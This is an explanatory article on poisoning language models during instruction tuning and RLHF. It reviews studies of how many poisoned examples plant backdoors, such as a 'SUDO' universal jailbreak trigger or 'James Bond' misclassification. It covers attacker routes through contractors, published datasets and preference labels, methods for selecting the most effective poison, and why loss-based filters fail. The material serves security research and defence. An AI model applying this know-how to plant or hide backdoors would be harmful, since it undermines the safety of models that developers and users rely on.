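# Poisoning during instruction tuning and RLHF: how many samples attackers need

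## How outsiders' data enters fine-tuning, and two ways to count poison

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker needs only a way to get chosen examples into the data set, not access to the model or the computers that train it. This is possible with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers take part of their training data from outsiders. Two papers from 2023 provide the reference figures for how much poisoned data an attack needs. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) planted a behaviour with about 100 examples. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) needed to poison about 5% of the human judgements that steer a later stage of training. The choice between a count and a percentage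 matters because an attacker who needs a fixed percentage must supply more examples as the data set grows.

Developers now disclose roughly where their training data comes from. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists sources including public data sets, private data from third parties, conversations with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (subject to users' opt-outs), material from vendors and hired professionals, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions data sets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where anyone can publish, and chats from users who pressed a feedback button or agreed to let their chats be used in training. Neither company breaks its list down by stage of training. Outsiders' data does enter training, but it is not public how much reaches the stages described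 below or how much the companies' filters remove first.

### Triggers, backdoors and false labels

Most of the attacks covered here plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. For example, an attacker could use "James Bond" as the trigger to make a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative label every review that mentions him as positive. The model still sorts other reviews correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

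To do this, the attacker adds poisoned examples, which are training examples they have written or relabelled to change what the model learns. In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct. For example, the attacker submits mildly favourable reviews that name Bond several times and marks them positive. A dirty-label attack uses false labels, such as a positive label on a review that calls the new Bond film a waste of an evening. Wan and colleagues, who used Bond as their main test phrase, explain that an attacker might accept the restriction to correct labels because a person checking the data by hand will find nothing wrong, and because the examples still work if the developer discards the labels and assigns new ones. False labels teach a stronger association, since the model has to learn that the trigger outweighs an otherwise hostile text, but they work only if nobody checks the examples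 closely.

The trigger also determines who encounters the planted behaviour. When ordinary users type "James Bond", they get the skewed answers. Rando and Tramèr instead used "SUDO", which few people would add to a question by accident. The attacker appends it to a harmful request to make the model comply when it would normally refuse.

### Instruction tuning

A language model begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The result can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning, the usual next step, is supervised fine-tuning of the pretrained model on instructions paired with good answers. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write its objective as

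$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an instruction, $y$ is its paired answer in the data set $D$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model $\pi$ gives to that answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data set. Lowering the average of $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$ makes the answers in $D$ more probable, whether they are good or bad. Anyone who writes $y$ therefore chooses what the model learns to imitate, and can also choose the inputs on which it does so if they write $x$ too.

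How much of the fine-tuning data an outsider controls depends on their role. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The instruction-tuning set held about 13,000 training prompts, and contractors wrote the answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the whole project through Upwork and Scale AI. Some prompts came from the contractors and others from customers who had tried earlier models on OpenAI's website, with a limit of 200 prompts per user. A malicious contractor could therefore write the answer to an instruction, while a malicious customer could choose only the instruction.

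Public collections give outsiders more control, because a contributor writes both the prompt and the response. Wan and colleagues point to Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection of tasks that invites submissions from anyone, and to FLAN-PaLM, a model fine-tuned on more than a thousand open data sets. Sanderson and colleagues simulated an attacker with this control by appending the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to harmful requests and replacing the refusals in the data with compliant answers.

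It is less clear whether an attacker could get poisoned data into a commercial fine-tuning set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) name infiltrating the contractor workforce as one route, but add that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of tampering with web pages.

### Preference data and the reward model

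Judging answers is often easier than writing good ones, so developers also collect preference data: prompts with two answers each, one marked as better by a human or a model. The tuned model writes the answers and the judge only compares them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Its objective is

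$$\min_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the answer marked as better and $y_l$ the other one. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that a judge would prefer $y_w$. If the reward model scores the marked answer 2 points higher, $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. Swap the mark, and the same scores give a loss of about 2.13. Training then pushes the scores towards the false judgement.

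In Rando and Tramèr's attack, a dishonest annotator writes a harmful prompt, adds the trigger at the end, and marks the more harmful of the model's two answers as better. These are dirty-label examples. If the attack works, the reward model ranks harmless answers higher on ordinary prompts and harmful ones higher on prompts with the trigger. Rando and Tramèr altered a data set that Anthropic had published in 2022, in which the same person chose the prompt and ranked the answers. They note that splitting the two jobs would make the attack harder.

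The labelling format also matters. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all its possible pairs, giving 6 comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine. Reversing one ranking of nine answers would therefore have made all 36 comparisons false. An odd judgement would not have stood out much, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

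Developers still hire people to judge answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers, engaged through data work platforms, who do "preference selection" among other tasks. Developers outside the big companies can more cheaply download preference data that others have published. An attacker who publishes such a dataset controls the prompts, both answers and the label.

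### From preferences to the final model: PPO and DPO

The reward model is a means to an end. In the last step of RLHF the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

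The KL term, averaged over the prompts, measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the instruction-tuned model from which this step starts. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

The expression $y\sim\pi$ matters to an attacker because it means that the model under training writes the answers, which the reward model then scores. InstructGPT's PPO stage used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and no human labels. An attacker can therefore influence this stage only through the prompts and a corrupted reward model. For the attack to work, the reward model must have learned to favour harmful answers after the trigger. Prompts with the trigger must also appear again in this stage, which Rando and Tramèr assume because the process they copied reuses its prompts.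 The language model must sometimes produce a harmful answer itself, since PPO cannot reinforce an answer that never occurs, and the gain in score must exceed the KL penalty. Rando and Tramèr expected RLHF to be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning, because the attacker can neither write nor label the answers at this stage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes this detour. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known solution to the objective above. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting the result into the reward model's objective yields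 a formula that trains the language model on preference data without a separate reward model:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Both answers now come from the data set, and a false mark directly raises the language model's probability of giving the harmful answer relative to the harmless one. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair's weight in training grows with how wrongly the model currently ranks its two answers, judged by the data set's own marks. All pairs start with the same weight. As honest pairs teach the model to prefer harmless answers, its ranking of a flipped pair becomes more wrong by that measure, and the pair's weight rises until the model has learned to treat the trigger as an exception.

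Some newer training methods use no preference data. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as Sanderson and colleagues describe it, the model generates several answers to a prompt and a fixed rule scores them, for instance by checking the solution to a math problem. An attacker then has no preference labels to corrupt, but can still target the instruction-tuning data.

### Poison count and poison share

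The poison count is the number of distinct poisoned examples in a training set. The poison share is the percentage of the set that those examples make up; papers also call it the poisoning rate or ratio. A count of 100 makes up 2% of a set of 5,000 examples but 0.02% of a set of 500,000.

Suppose an attack has succeeded with 100 poisoned examples among 5,000. That result fits equally well with a rule that the attacker needs 100 examples and a rule that the attacker needs 2% of the data. The two rules give different answers for a larger data set, where 2% is more than 100 examples.

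| Size of training set | Poisoned examples needed if the share is fixed at 2% | Share needed if the count is fixed at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 500,000 | 10,000 | 0.02% |

If an attack requires a fixed share of the data, growth protects the developer, because the attacker must supply proportionally more poisoned examples. If it requires a fixed number, the attacker needs no more examples as the data set grows, and has more opportunities to insert them because there are more contributors and less scrutiny per example. Souly and colleagues set out this contrast for pretraining, where earlier studies had assumed that attackers control a fixed percentage of the data. They also gave a reason to doubt that the percentage is what matters. Larger models train on more clean data, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. The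 requirement could also fall between a fixed share and a fixed number. If it grew with the square root of the data set's size, the attacker in the table would need 1,000 examples in a data set of 500,000, a share of 0.2%.

The difference has practical consequences for safeguards. A limit like InstructGPT's 200 prompts per user would keep any single account far below 5% of the 33,000 prompts in its reward-model data, which is 1,650. It would not keep the same account from supplying 100. (Customers there wrote only prompts, so they could not have carried out either attack alone.)

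An experiment at one data set size cannot decide between the two rules. A researcher has to hold the poison count fixed and vary the amount of clean data, or do the reverse. Published percentages also may not refer to the whole data set. Sanderson and colleagues trained on 24,500 instruction examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and they report the poisoned share for instruction tuning as a percentage of those 4,500. Their 2% is therefore 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of the whole set. Repeated exposure does not change the poison count either. Over ten epochs (full passes through the data set), 100 poisoned examples produce 1,000 exposures, but the count is still 100.

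Thresholds from different studies are not directly comparable even when the units match, because researchers measure success differently. Many report an attack success rate, which is how often the planted behaviour appears when a test input contains the trigger, but the behaviours vary widely. In their main experiment, Wan and colleagues counted how often the model misclassified negative texts as positive, an error that can consist of a single wrong word. Sanderson and colleagues counted harmful answers to harmful questions, judging the answers by reading them. Souly and colleagues used a different measure for each planted behaviour: a rise in perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) for gibberish, the rate of switching from English to German, and the rate of compliance with harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr used a reward model trained on clean data to score their final models'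 answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and looked for a gap between the two sets of scores. An attack that made a model comply with one triggered request in three could produce a visible gap on that test but would fall short of a 90% success threshold.

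## One hundred examples in instruction tuning (Wan et al., May 2023)

Wan and colleagues ran two experiments on language models that they instruction-tuned themselves. In the polarity experiment, about 100 poisoned examples made a model classify most of the hostile texts that mentioned James Bond, the trigger phrase, as positive. In the arbitrary-task experiment, they tried to make the model fail at any task, from translation to summarizing, when the trigger appeared. The figure of 100 comes from the polarity experiment, where the poisoned examples were about 2% of the training data and the model was trained on each of them ten times.

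### Choosing the poisoned examples

The simplest attack would be to add texts that praise Bond, with positive labels. Wan and colleagues wanted examples with a stronger effect. The best existing methods for designing poison use higher-order gradients, which take too much compute to calculate for models with more than 10 billion parameters. The researchers instead worked out which examples would do most to corrupt a much simpler model, then searched for texts with the same properties.

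The simple model is a linear classifier that counts words and short phrases:

$$p(\mathrm{POS}\mid x)=\sigma\big(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_{|V|}x_{|V|}\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times phrase $i$ occurs in the text, $w_i$ is the weight of that phrase, $V$ is the vocabulary and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. One of the phrases is the trigger, with count $x_T$ and weight $w_T$. The attacker wants training to raise $w_T$ until a mention of Bond outweighs everything else in a hostile review. For a text with a positive label, the loss is $L=-\log p(\mathrm{POS}\mid x)$, and its gradient with respect to the trigger's weight is

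$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T}=-\frac{x_T}{1+e^{\,w_1x_1+\dots+w_{|V|}x_{|V|}}}=-x_T\,\big(1-p(\mathrm{POS}\mid x)\big)$$

Training moves each weight against its gradient, so a large negative gradient increases $w_T$ substantially. A text labeled positive therefore has a strong effect if it repeats the trigger and the classifier gives it a low probability of being positive. The gradient is −2.4 for a text with three mentions and a 20% probability, but only −0.1 for a text with one mention and a 90% probability, because the classifier's prediction is already close to the label.

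Wan and colleagues turned these two criteria into a score for ranking candidates:

$$\phi(x)=\mathrm{Norm}\big(\mathrm{count}(x)\big)-\mathrm{Norm}\big(p(\mathrm{POS}\mid x)\big)$$

The function $\mathrm{count}(x)$ counts the mentions of the trigger, and $\mathrm{Norm}$ rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1 across all candidates. The probability now comes from an instruction-tuned language model that the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's model, whose weights the attacker cannot see. Because the score uses subtraction where the gradient uses multiplication, it is a rule of thumb even for the linear classifier.

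Wan et al. created candidate poison examples by using name-recognition software to replace people's names in existing data sets with the trigger, "James Bond". For the dirty-label attack, they picked strongly negative texts and gave them positive labels. One of these, which begins "An amalgam of James Bond, James Bond, and James Bond", is a complaint about a lack of energy. For the clean-label attack, they searched the positive texts. Many of the top candidates were negative texts with wrong labels, which they removed by hand. The remaining texts were often only marginally positive, such as "Hey James Bond!"

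The scoring did not help everywhere. With 100 dirty-label examples, randomly chosen ones misled the model on 83.8% of test inputs in sentiment tasks, against 69.2% for the scored ones. On toxicity tasks, where the model has to spot abusive comments, random examples reached only 37.7% and scored ones 70.7%. Wan and colleagues kept the scoring because it spread the effect more evenly. There were four sentiment tasks and nine toxicity tasks in the test set, so the averages come to roughly 52% for random examples and 70% for scored ones. An attacker who picked examples carelessly would thus have got less out of the same 100. (Both averages are well below the 92.8% that 100 dirty-label examples reached in the main experiment. Wan and colleagues do not say which model they used for this comparison.)

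### The polarity experiment

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an openly available language model, in sizes of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They used the recipe of Tk-Instruct, an existing instruction-tuned T5, and trained for ten epochs on ten data sets of about 500 examples each, half on sentiment and half on toxicity. They spread between 20 and 400 poisoned examples evenly over five of the data sets, including IMDb film reviews and Yelp business reviews. With 100 poisoned examples, each of those five data sets contained 20.

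Wan et al. tested the model on thirteen classification tasks absent from training. These included classifying product reviews and tweets, and detecting threats, insults and hate speech. They inserted "James Bond" into texts whose correct label was negative and counted how often the model classified them as positive or harmless. A poisoned model might classify a violent threat as no threat because it contained the name.

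The misclassification rate was 92.8% with 100 dirty-label examples and 55.6% with 100 clean-label examples. The clean-label rate rose to 71.6% with 200 examples and 77.6% with 400. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer. Wan and colleagues write in their conclusion that attacks can succeed with as few as 100 correctly labelled examples, a claim based on the 55.6% result. That rate is a serious weakness in a classifier, but the attack still failed on more than four inputs in ten.

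Other triggers worked about as well, including "Apple iPhone" and even "this talentless actor", which the model learned to treat as praise. The attack also worked in reverse, with a misclassification rate of 81% when "James Bond" was made a negative phrase. Single runs were noisy, and the 11B model's result with 200 poisoned examples did not fit the general upward trend. Over three runs of the 3B model, the average misclassification rate rose fairly steadily with the number of poisoned examples.

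The ten data sets of 500 examples total about 5,000, so 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of the training data. Across the whole experiment, the poisoned share ranged from 0.4% to 8%. The 2% share is closer to Rando and Tramèr's 5% than the count of 100 suggests. Wan and colleagues varied the amount of poison but not the amount of clean data, so their experiment cannot show whether the count or the share matters.

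### Breaking any task

For the arbitrary-task experiment, Wan and colleagues used the full split of Super-NaturalInstructions, with 756 training tasks and 119 held-out tasks from categories absent from training. They poisoned between 2 and 72 of the training tasks.

A task such as summarizing has no positive label to assign, so Wan et al. tried using either a random token from the model's vocabulary or the trigger phrase itself as the false answer. For example, they replaced "Five years" with "James Bond" as the answer to a question about how often a Chopin society awards a prize. They then measured how far the model's score fell when they inserted the trigger into test inputs. An unpoisoned model also loses some points on this test, because the reference answers still contain the original names.

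Repeating the trigger worked better: it lowered scores by an average of 39.3 points, compared with 20.0 for random tokens. The poisoned models often produced a single letter or nothing instead of repeating the phrase. Their answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model. On inputs without the trigger, they scored slightly higher than the unpoisoned model (47.4 against 46.2).

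The attack's success depended heavily on the number of poisoned tasks. Wan and colleagues divided 756 poisoned examples among different numbers of tasks. With two tasks, or 378 examples in each, the model lost 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost. With 18 tasks, losses ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points depending on the training run. With 36 tasks, or 21 examples in each, the model lost between 42.9 and 46.0 points in every run. When the trigger appears in only two tasks, the model can presumably learn the false answers as a quirk of those tasks, which would explain why the effect does not spread.

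With only five poison examples in each poisoned task, the attack still caused an average loss of 38.8 points. Wan and colleagues do not state how many tasks they poisoned in this test, so the total number of poison examples cannot be calculated. In the abstract they give the figure of 100 for this attack as well, and in the introduction they mention 100 examples spread over 36 tasks as an illustration. The only total for which they report a result is 756. They also refer to "hundreds of held-out tasks" in the published abstract, although the test set had 119.

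### Are larger models easier to poison?

Wan and colleagues state in the abstract that larger models are "increasingly vulnerable to poisoning", but their two experiments show different trends with model size. The polarity figures below are for 100 dirty-label examples and come from the summary in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024).

| Model size | Polarity test: misclassified inputs | Arbitrary-task test: points lost |
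|---|---|---|
| 770 million | about 40% | 36.9 |
| 3 billion | nearly 100% | similar to the 770M model |
| 11 billion | nearly 100% | 25.0 |

In the polarity test, the 3B model misclassified inputs more than twice as often as the 770M model. The 3B model's rate was already so close to 100% that the 11B model adds little to this comparison. Two other results from the same test also support an effect of size. In the clean-label version, where rates stayed well below 100%, the 770M model reached only 24.8%, compared with the 55.6% reported above. Larger models also needed fewer epochs to reach a given misclassification rate. Wan and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at learning from few examples and applying what they learn to other tasks, which is useful when the data aren't poisoned.

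In the arbitrary-task test, however, the largest model was the most robust, losing about 12 points less than the smallest. That gap could be partly chance, because runs with 18 poisoned tasks differed by as much as 35 points. Wan and colleagues do not state how many tasks they poisoned when they compared model sizes. If noise is a reason to discount the 11B model's robustness, it is also a reason for caution about the polarity result.

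Bowen and colleagues call the findings mixed. They say they tested 24 models themselves because the evidence came from two experiments on three sizes of a single model family, without error bars or statistical tests. The claim in Wan and colleagues' abstract is too broad for their results, which showed that a T5 model with 3 billion parameters was easier to poison than one with 770 million for one kind of behaviour. In their discussion section, they write more carefully that the trend appears "in some settings". *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless repeats the broader finding that larger models seemed more susceptible, and treats it as a concern about the trend towards ever larger models.

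### What ten epochs mean for the figure of 100

The misclassification rate reached 92.8% after ten epochs. When Wan and colleagues stopped training the same 3B model after two epochs, the rate was 21.4%. It rose fastest between the third and sixth epochs. So 100 dirty-label examples were enough when the model saw each of them ten times at a learning rate of 0.00001. If a developer trained on the same data for only one or two epochs, the attack would be much weaker unless the attacker supplied more examples. Wan and colleagues did not measure how many more the attacker would need.

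Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, found a similar dependence in small models that summarize code. The poisoned examples trained the models to output a false summary when the code contained a certain useless line. With 5 or 10 poisoned examples among 10,000, the attack success rate was lower in the first three epochs than in the fourth to tenth. With 500, it exceeded 99% after one epoch, so more poison can make up for fewer passes through the data. But extra epochs did not always help the attacker. With 5 poisoned examples, the attack success rate on one model fell from over 90% after four epochs to about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized the five examples, so the trigger no longer worked in unfamiliar code.

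An attack's success may ultimately depend on how many training steps include poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues also varied the batch size, the number of examples that a model processes before each update of its weights. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate fell from above 80% at a batch size of 1 to below 5% at a batch size of 32. Larger batches mean fewer updates, and they mix each poisoned example with more clean ones. Souly and colleagues, who saw a related pattern in pretraining, suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. If so, the exact number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training settings. Repeating the examples over several epochs is not essential, since Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in a single epoch of fine-tuning, at five times the learning rate that Wan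 and colleagues used.

### Defences and their costs

Wan and colleagues reasoned that poisoned examples are outliers, which a model learns later than the rest of the data, so training less should weaken the attack more than it lowers ordinary accuracy. They tested this by stopping after two epochs and, separately, by cutting the learning rate to a tenth. They also tried to remove the poisoned examples before training. The figures below are for the 3B model with 100 dirty-label examples.

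| Defence | Misclassification rate | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten epochs) | 92.8% | none |
| Stopping after two epochs | 21.4% | 4.5 points |
| Learning rate of 0.000001 | 29.9% | 8.0 points |
| Removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0 points |

Stopping training early preserved more accuracy and weakened the attack more than lowering the learning rate did. Filtering reduced accuracy the least but left the attack strongest. None of these defences restored normal behaviour, and each lowers accuracy whether or not the data is poisoned. Wan and colleagues note that developers would normally not know if it was, and would have to decide how much accuracy to give up as a precaution.

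The filter relies on the loss, which is high when the model assigns the given answer a low probability. Wan and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned data for two epochs, then ranked every training example by its loss, from highest to lowest. Half of the poisoned examples were in the top 6.3%. Wan and colleagues discarded these 314 examples, about 50 of them poisoned and roughly 260 clean, and trained a new model on the rest, which still included the other 50 or so poisoned examples.

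Filtering out high-loss examples works best if the loss is measured at the right point in training. Before any fine-tuning, the clean examples also had high loss, and catching half of the poison would have required discarding 22.4% of the data. After six epochs, the model had learned the false labels so well that catching half would have required discarding 53.2%, which is slightly worse than deleting examples at random.

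The filter has performed poorly in later tests. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested it against an attack that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. The test used Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, with 10,000 training examples, 1% of them poisoned. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned examples. The proposed explanation is that the model could already refuse requests, so the planted refusals did not have unusually high loss. But this test measured the loss after six epochs, by which point the filter had already failed for Wan and colleagues.

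Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They studied poisoned data that also raises a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use it, and measured the loss after two epochs, as Wan and colleagues had done. The filter can work only if poisoned examples tend to have higher loss than clean ones. On all three tasks the poisoned examples had lower loss, and on two of them virtually every poisoned example had lower loss than every clean one. Their models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, had apparently learned the planted behaviour within two epochs, whereas the T5 model of Wan and colleagues had barely begun to. Wu and colleagues suggest that removing the examples with the lowest loss might catch such poison. But a developer would then have to know in advance which kind of poison to expect, because a low-loss filter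 would keep the false labels that Wan and colleagues caught by their high loss.

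## Five percent of human feedback (Rando and Tramèr, November 2023), and its re-tests

Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a universal jailbreak backdoor, a single trigger that makes a chat model comply with any harmful request, including requests on subjects the poisoned examples never covered. Wan and colleagues had aimed at narrower behaviours. In RLHF, a backdoor has to survive reward model training and then PPO. Poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to corrupt the reward model, but the backdoor reached the language model only when 5% of the data was poisoned.

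### Poisoning the reward model

Rando and Tramèr used the 42,537 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's data set because collecting new human judgements would have cost too much. They added "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the labels on the two answers in a random subset of the comparisons. They then fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 and turned the results into reward models. The table shows how often the reward models scored the harmless answer higher on about 2,200 test comparisons with "SUDO" added.

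| Poison share | Poison count | Accuracy with trigger, 7B | Accuracy with trigger, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

If the trigger reversed all of the 7B model's rankings, accuracy would fall from 73.3% to 26.7%. Poisoning 5% of the feedback brought accuracy with the trigger close to 26.7%, so more poison could add little. Without the trigger, the poisoned reward models' accuracy stayed between 74% and 77%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the poisoning.

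The choice of trigger made little difference at this step. Six other strings, including a single dollar sign, worked about as well. Choosing the comparisons with the largest gap in harmfulness strengthened the attack at 3% but weakened it at 0.5%.

### From the reward model to the language model

Rando and Tramèr then ran PPO for one epoch, using 7B reward models for both sizes of language model to save compute. For both sizes, answers to the 224 test prompts received clearly different scores with and without the trigger only when at least 5% of the data was poisoned. Results from two sizes are weak evidence about the effect of scale, especially since both learned from reward models of the same size.

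With the trigger, the 7B reward model was right 30.4% of the time at 4% poisoning and 28.2% at 5%, so its accuracy does not explain why 5% worked and 4% did not. Rando and Tramèr point to two other effects of additional poison. It makes the reward model more confident in its false rankings, which gives the language model a larger gain in score for a harmful answer. It also puts more prompts with the trigger into the PPO stage, which gives the language model more chances to produce a harmful answer and be rewarded for it.

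They also suggest that RLHF resists poison because it already has to cope with noisy labels from human annotators, who often disagree. They did not test this hypothesis, and their results fit it poorly, because 212 false labels were enough to corrupt the reward model, the part of RLHF that learns from the noisy labels.

Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the feedback may be impractical for a real attacker. That depends on how many people label the data. If InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had shared the comparisons equally, two of them would have supplied 5%.

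### Is it 5%, or 2,127 examples?

Rando and Tramèr also poisoned 3% of the data and ran PPO for two epochs instead of one. The backdoor now appeared, but it was weaker than with 5% poisoning and one epoch. They take this as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training.

The test shows that repeated exposure cannot fully replace additional examples. Two passes over 1,276 poisoned prompts make 2,552 exposures, more than the 2,127 in the stronger attack. But it does not show that the share of poisoned data matters more than the count, because the weaker attack also had fewer distinct examples. Its reward model was also less corrupted, with 38.2% accuracy on triggered comparisons. Every run used the same 42,537 comparisons, so share and count always rose together, and the threshold could equally be a share of 5% or a count of about 2,100. Souly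 and colleagues did vary the amount of clean data in supervised fine-tuning, and found that the count mattered.

The threshold also depends on how general the backdoor has to be. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, choosing the most harmful ones, the attack succeeded at a poisoning rate of 3%. It worked well on requests about murder but spread little to other subjects.

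In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) describe an attack on user feedback in which someone who can only write prompts and vote on the answers teaches a model false facts. To find out how much such training could achieve at best, they first put poisoned examples directly into the data. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials. The poisoned share was twice Rando and Tramèr's, but the number of poisoned examples was less than a tenth of theirs, although a false fact is a much narrower target than a universal jailbreak.

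### Selected comparisons and DPO

Under DPO, a backdoor has to survive only one training stage. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough to implant one. They used the same 42,537 comparisons and also poisoned them by adding a trigger and swapping which response was marked as preferred. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, each with about 7 billion parameters.

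The biggest difference was the choice of comparisons to poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model with DPO on clean data. They then calculated how strongly this model preferred the answer labeled as better in each human comparison, and poisoned the comparisons with the strongest preference. Swapping the labels on these pairs exploits the extra weight DPO gives to pairs the model ranks wrongly. The table shows the results for Llama 2 after five epochs. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5.

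| Poison share | Random comparisons | Selected comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By this measure, poisoning a selected 0.5% of comparisons did as much harm as poisoning a random 4%, but only after several epochs. After two epochs, the ratings at 0.5% were 2.09 for selected comparisons and 1.99 for random ones. In Mistral and Gemma, a clean reward model still judged the attack with 0.5% selected comparisons clearly weaker than the one with 4% random comparisons. At 1%, selected comparisons roughly matched or beat 4% random ones in all three models, so 1% is the safer figure.

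Most of the gap between 0.5% and Rando and Tramèr's 5% seems to come from how the poisoned examples were selected rather than from DPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that randomly selected poison began to work at 4% to 5% under both DPO and PPO, and a direct comparison at 10% gave similar results. DPO may still be more vulnerable to carefully selected poison, though careful selection made little difference to Rando and Tramèr's reward models.

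An attacker who selects which comparisons to poison also needs access to the whole data set and a cleanly trained copy of the target model. The best comparisons for one model are often not the best for another. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An annotator who sees only their own comparisons could not carry out this attack, but someone who publishes a complete data set could if they know which model will be trained on it.

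### Twenty-two models at the same poison share

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models, mainly using DPO. In one attack, the trigger "What do you think?" made the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. In the other, the trigger lowered one quality of the answer, such as helpfulness or honesty. Poisoned comparisons made up 3% of the data for the first attack (about 4,800 of 160,800) and 5% for the second (3,098 of 61,966).

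With the same share of poisoned data, the rate of mentions, averaged over the four planted topics, rose by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. The choice of trigger also mattered, unlike in Rando and Tramèr's tests of reward models. In Llama-3-8B, mentions of Tesla rose by 6 points with "What do you think?" as the trigger and by 97 points with "SUDO". Fu and colleagues observed that triggers tend to work better when they do not fit the surrounding text.

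They also varied the share between 0.01% and 5% and found a log-linear relation, in which the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rises in a straight line with the share. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, the fitted line is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

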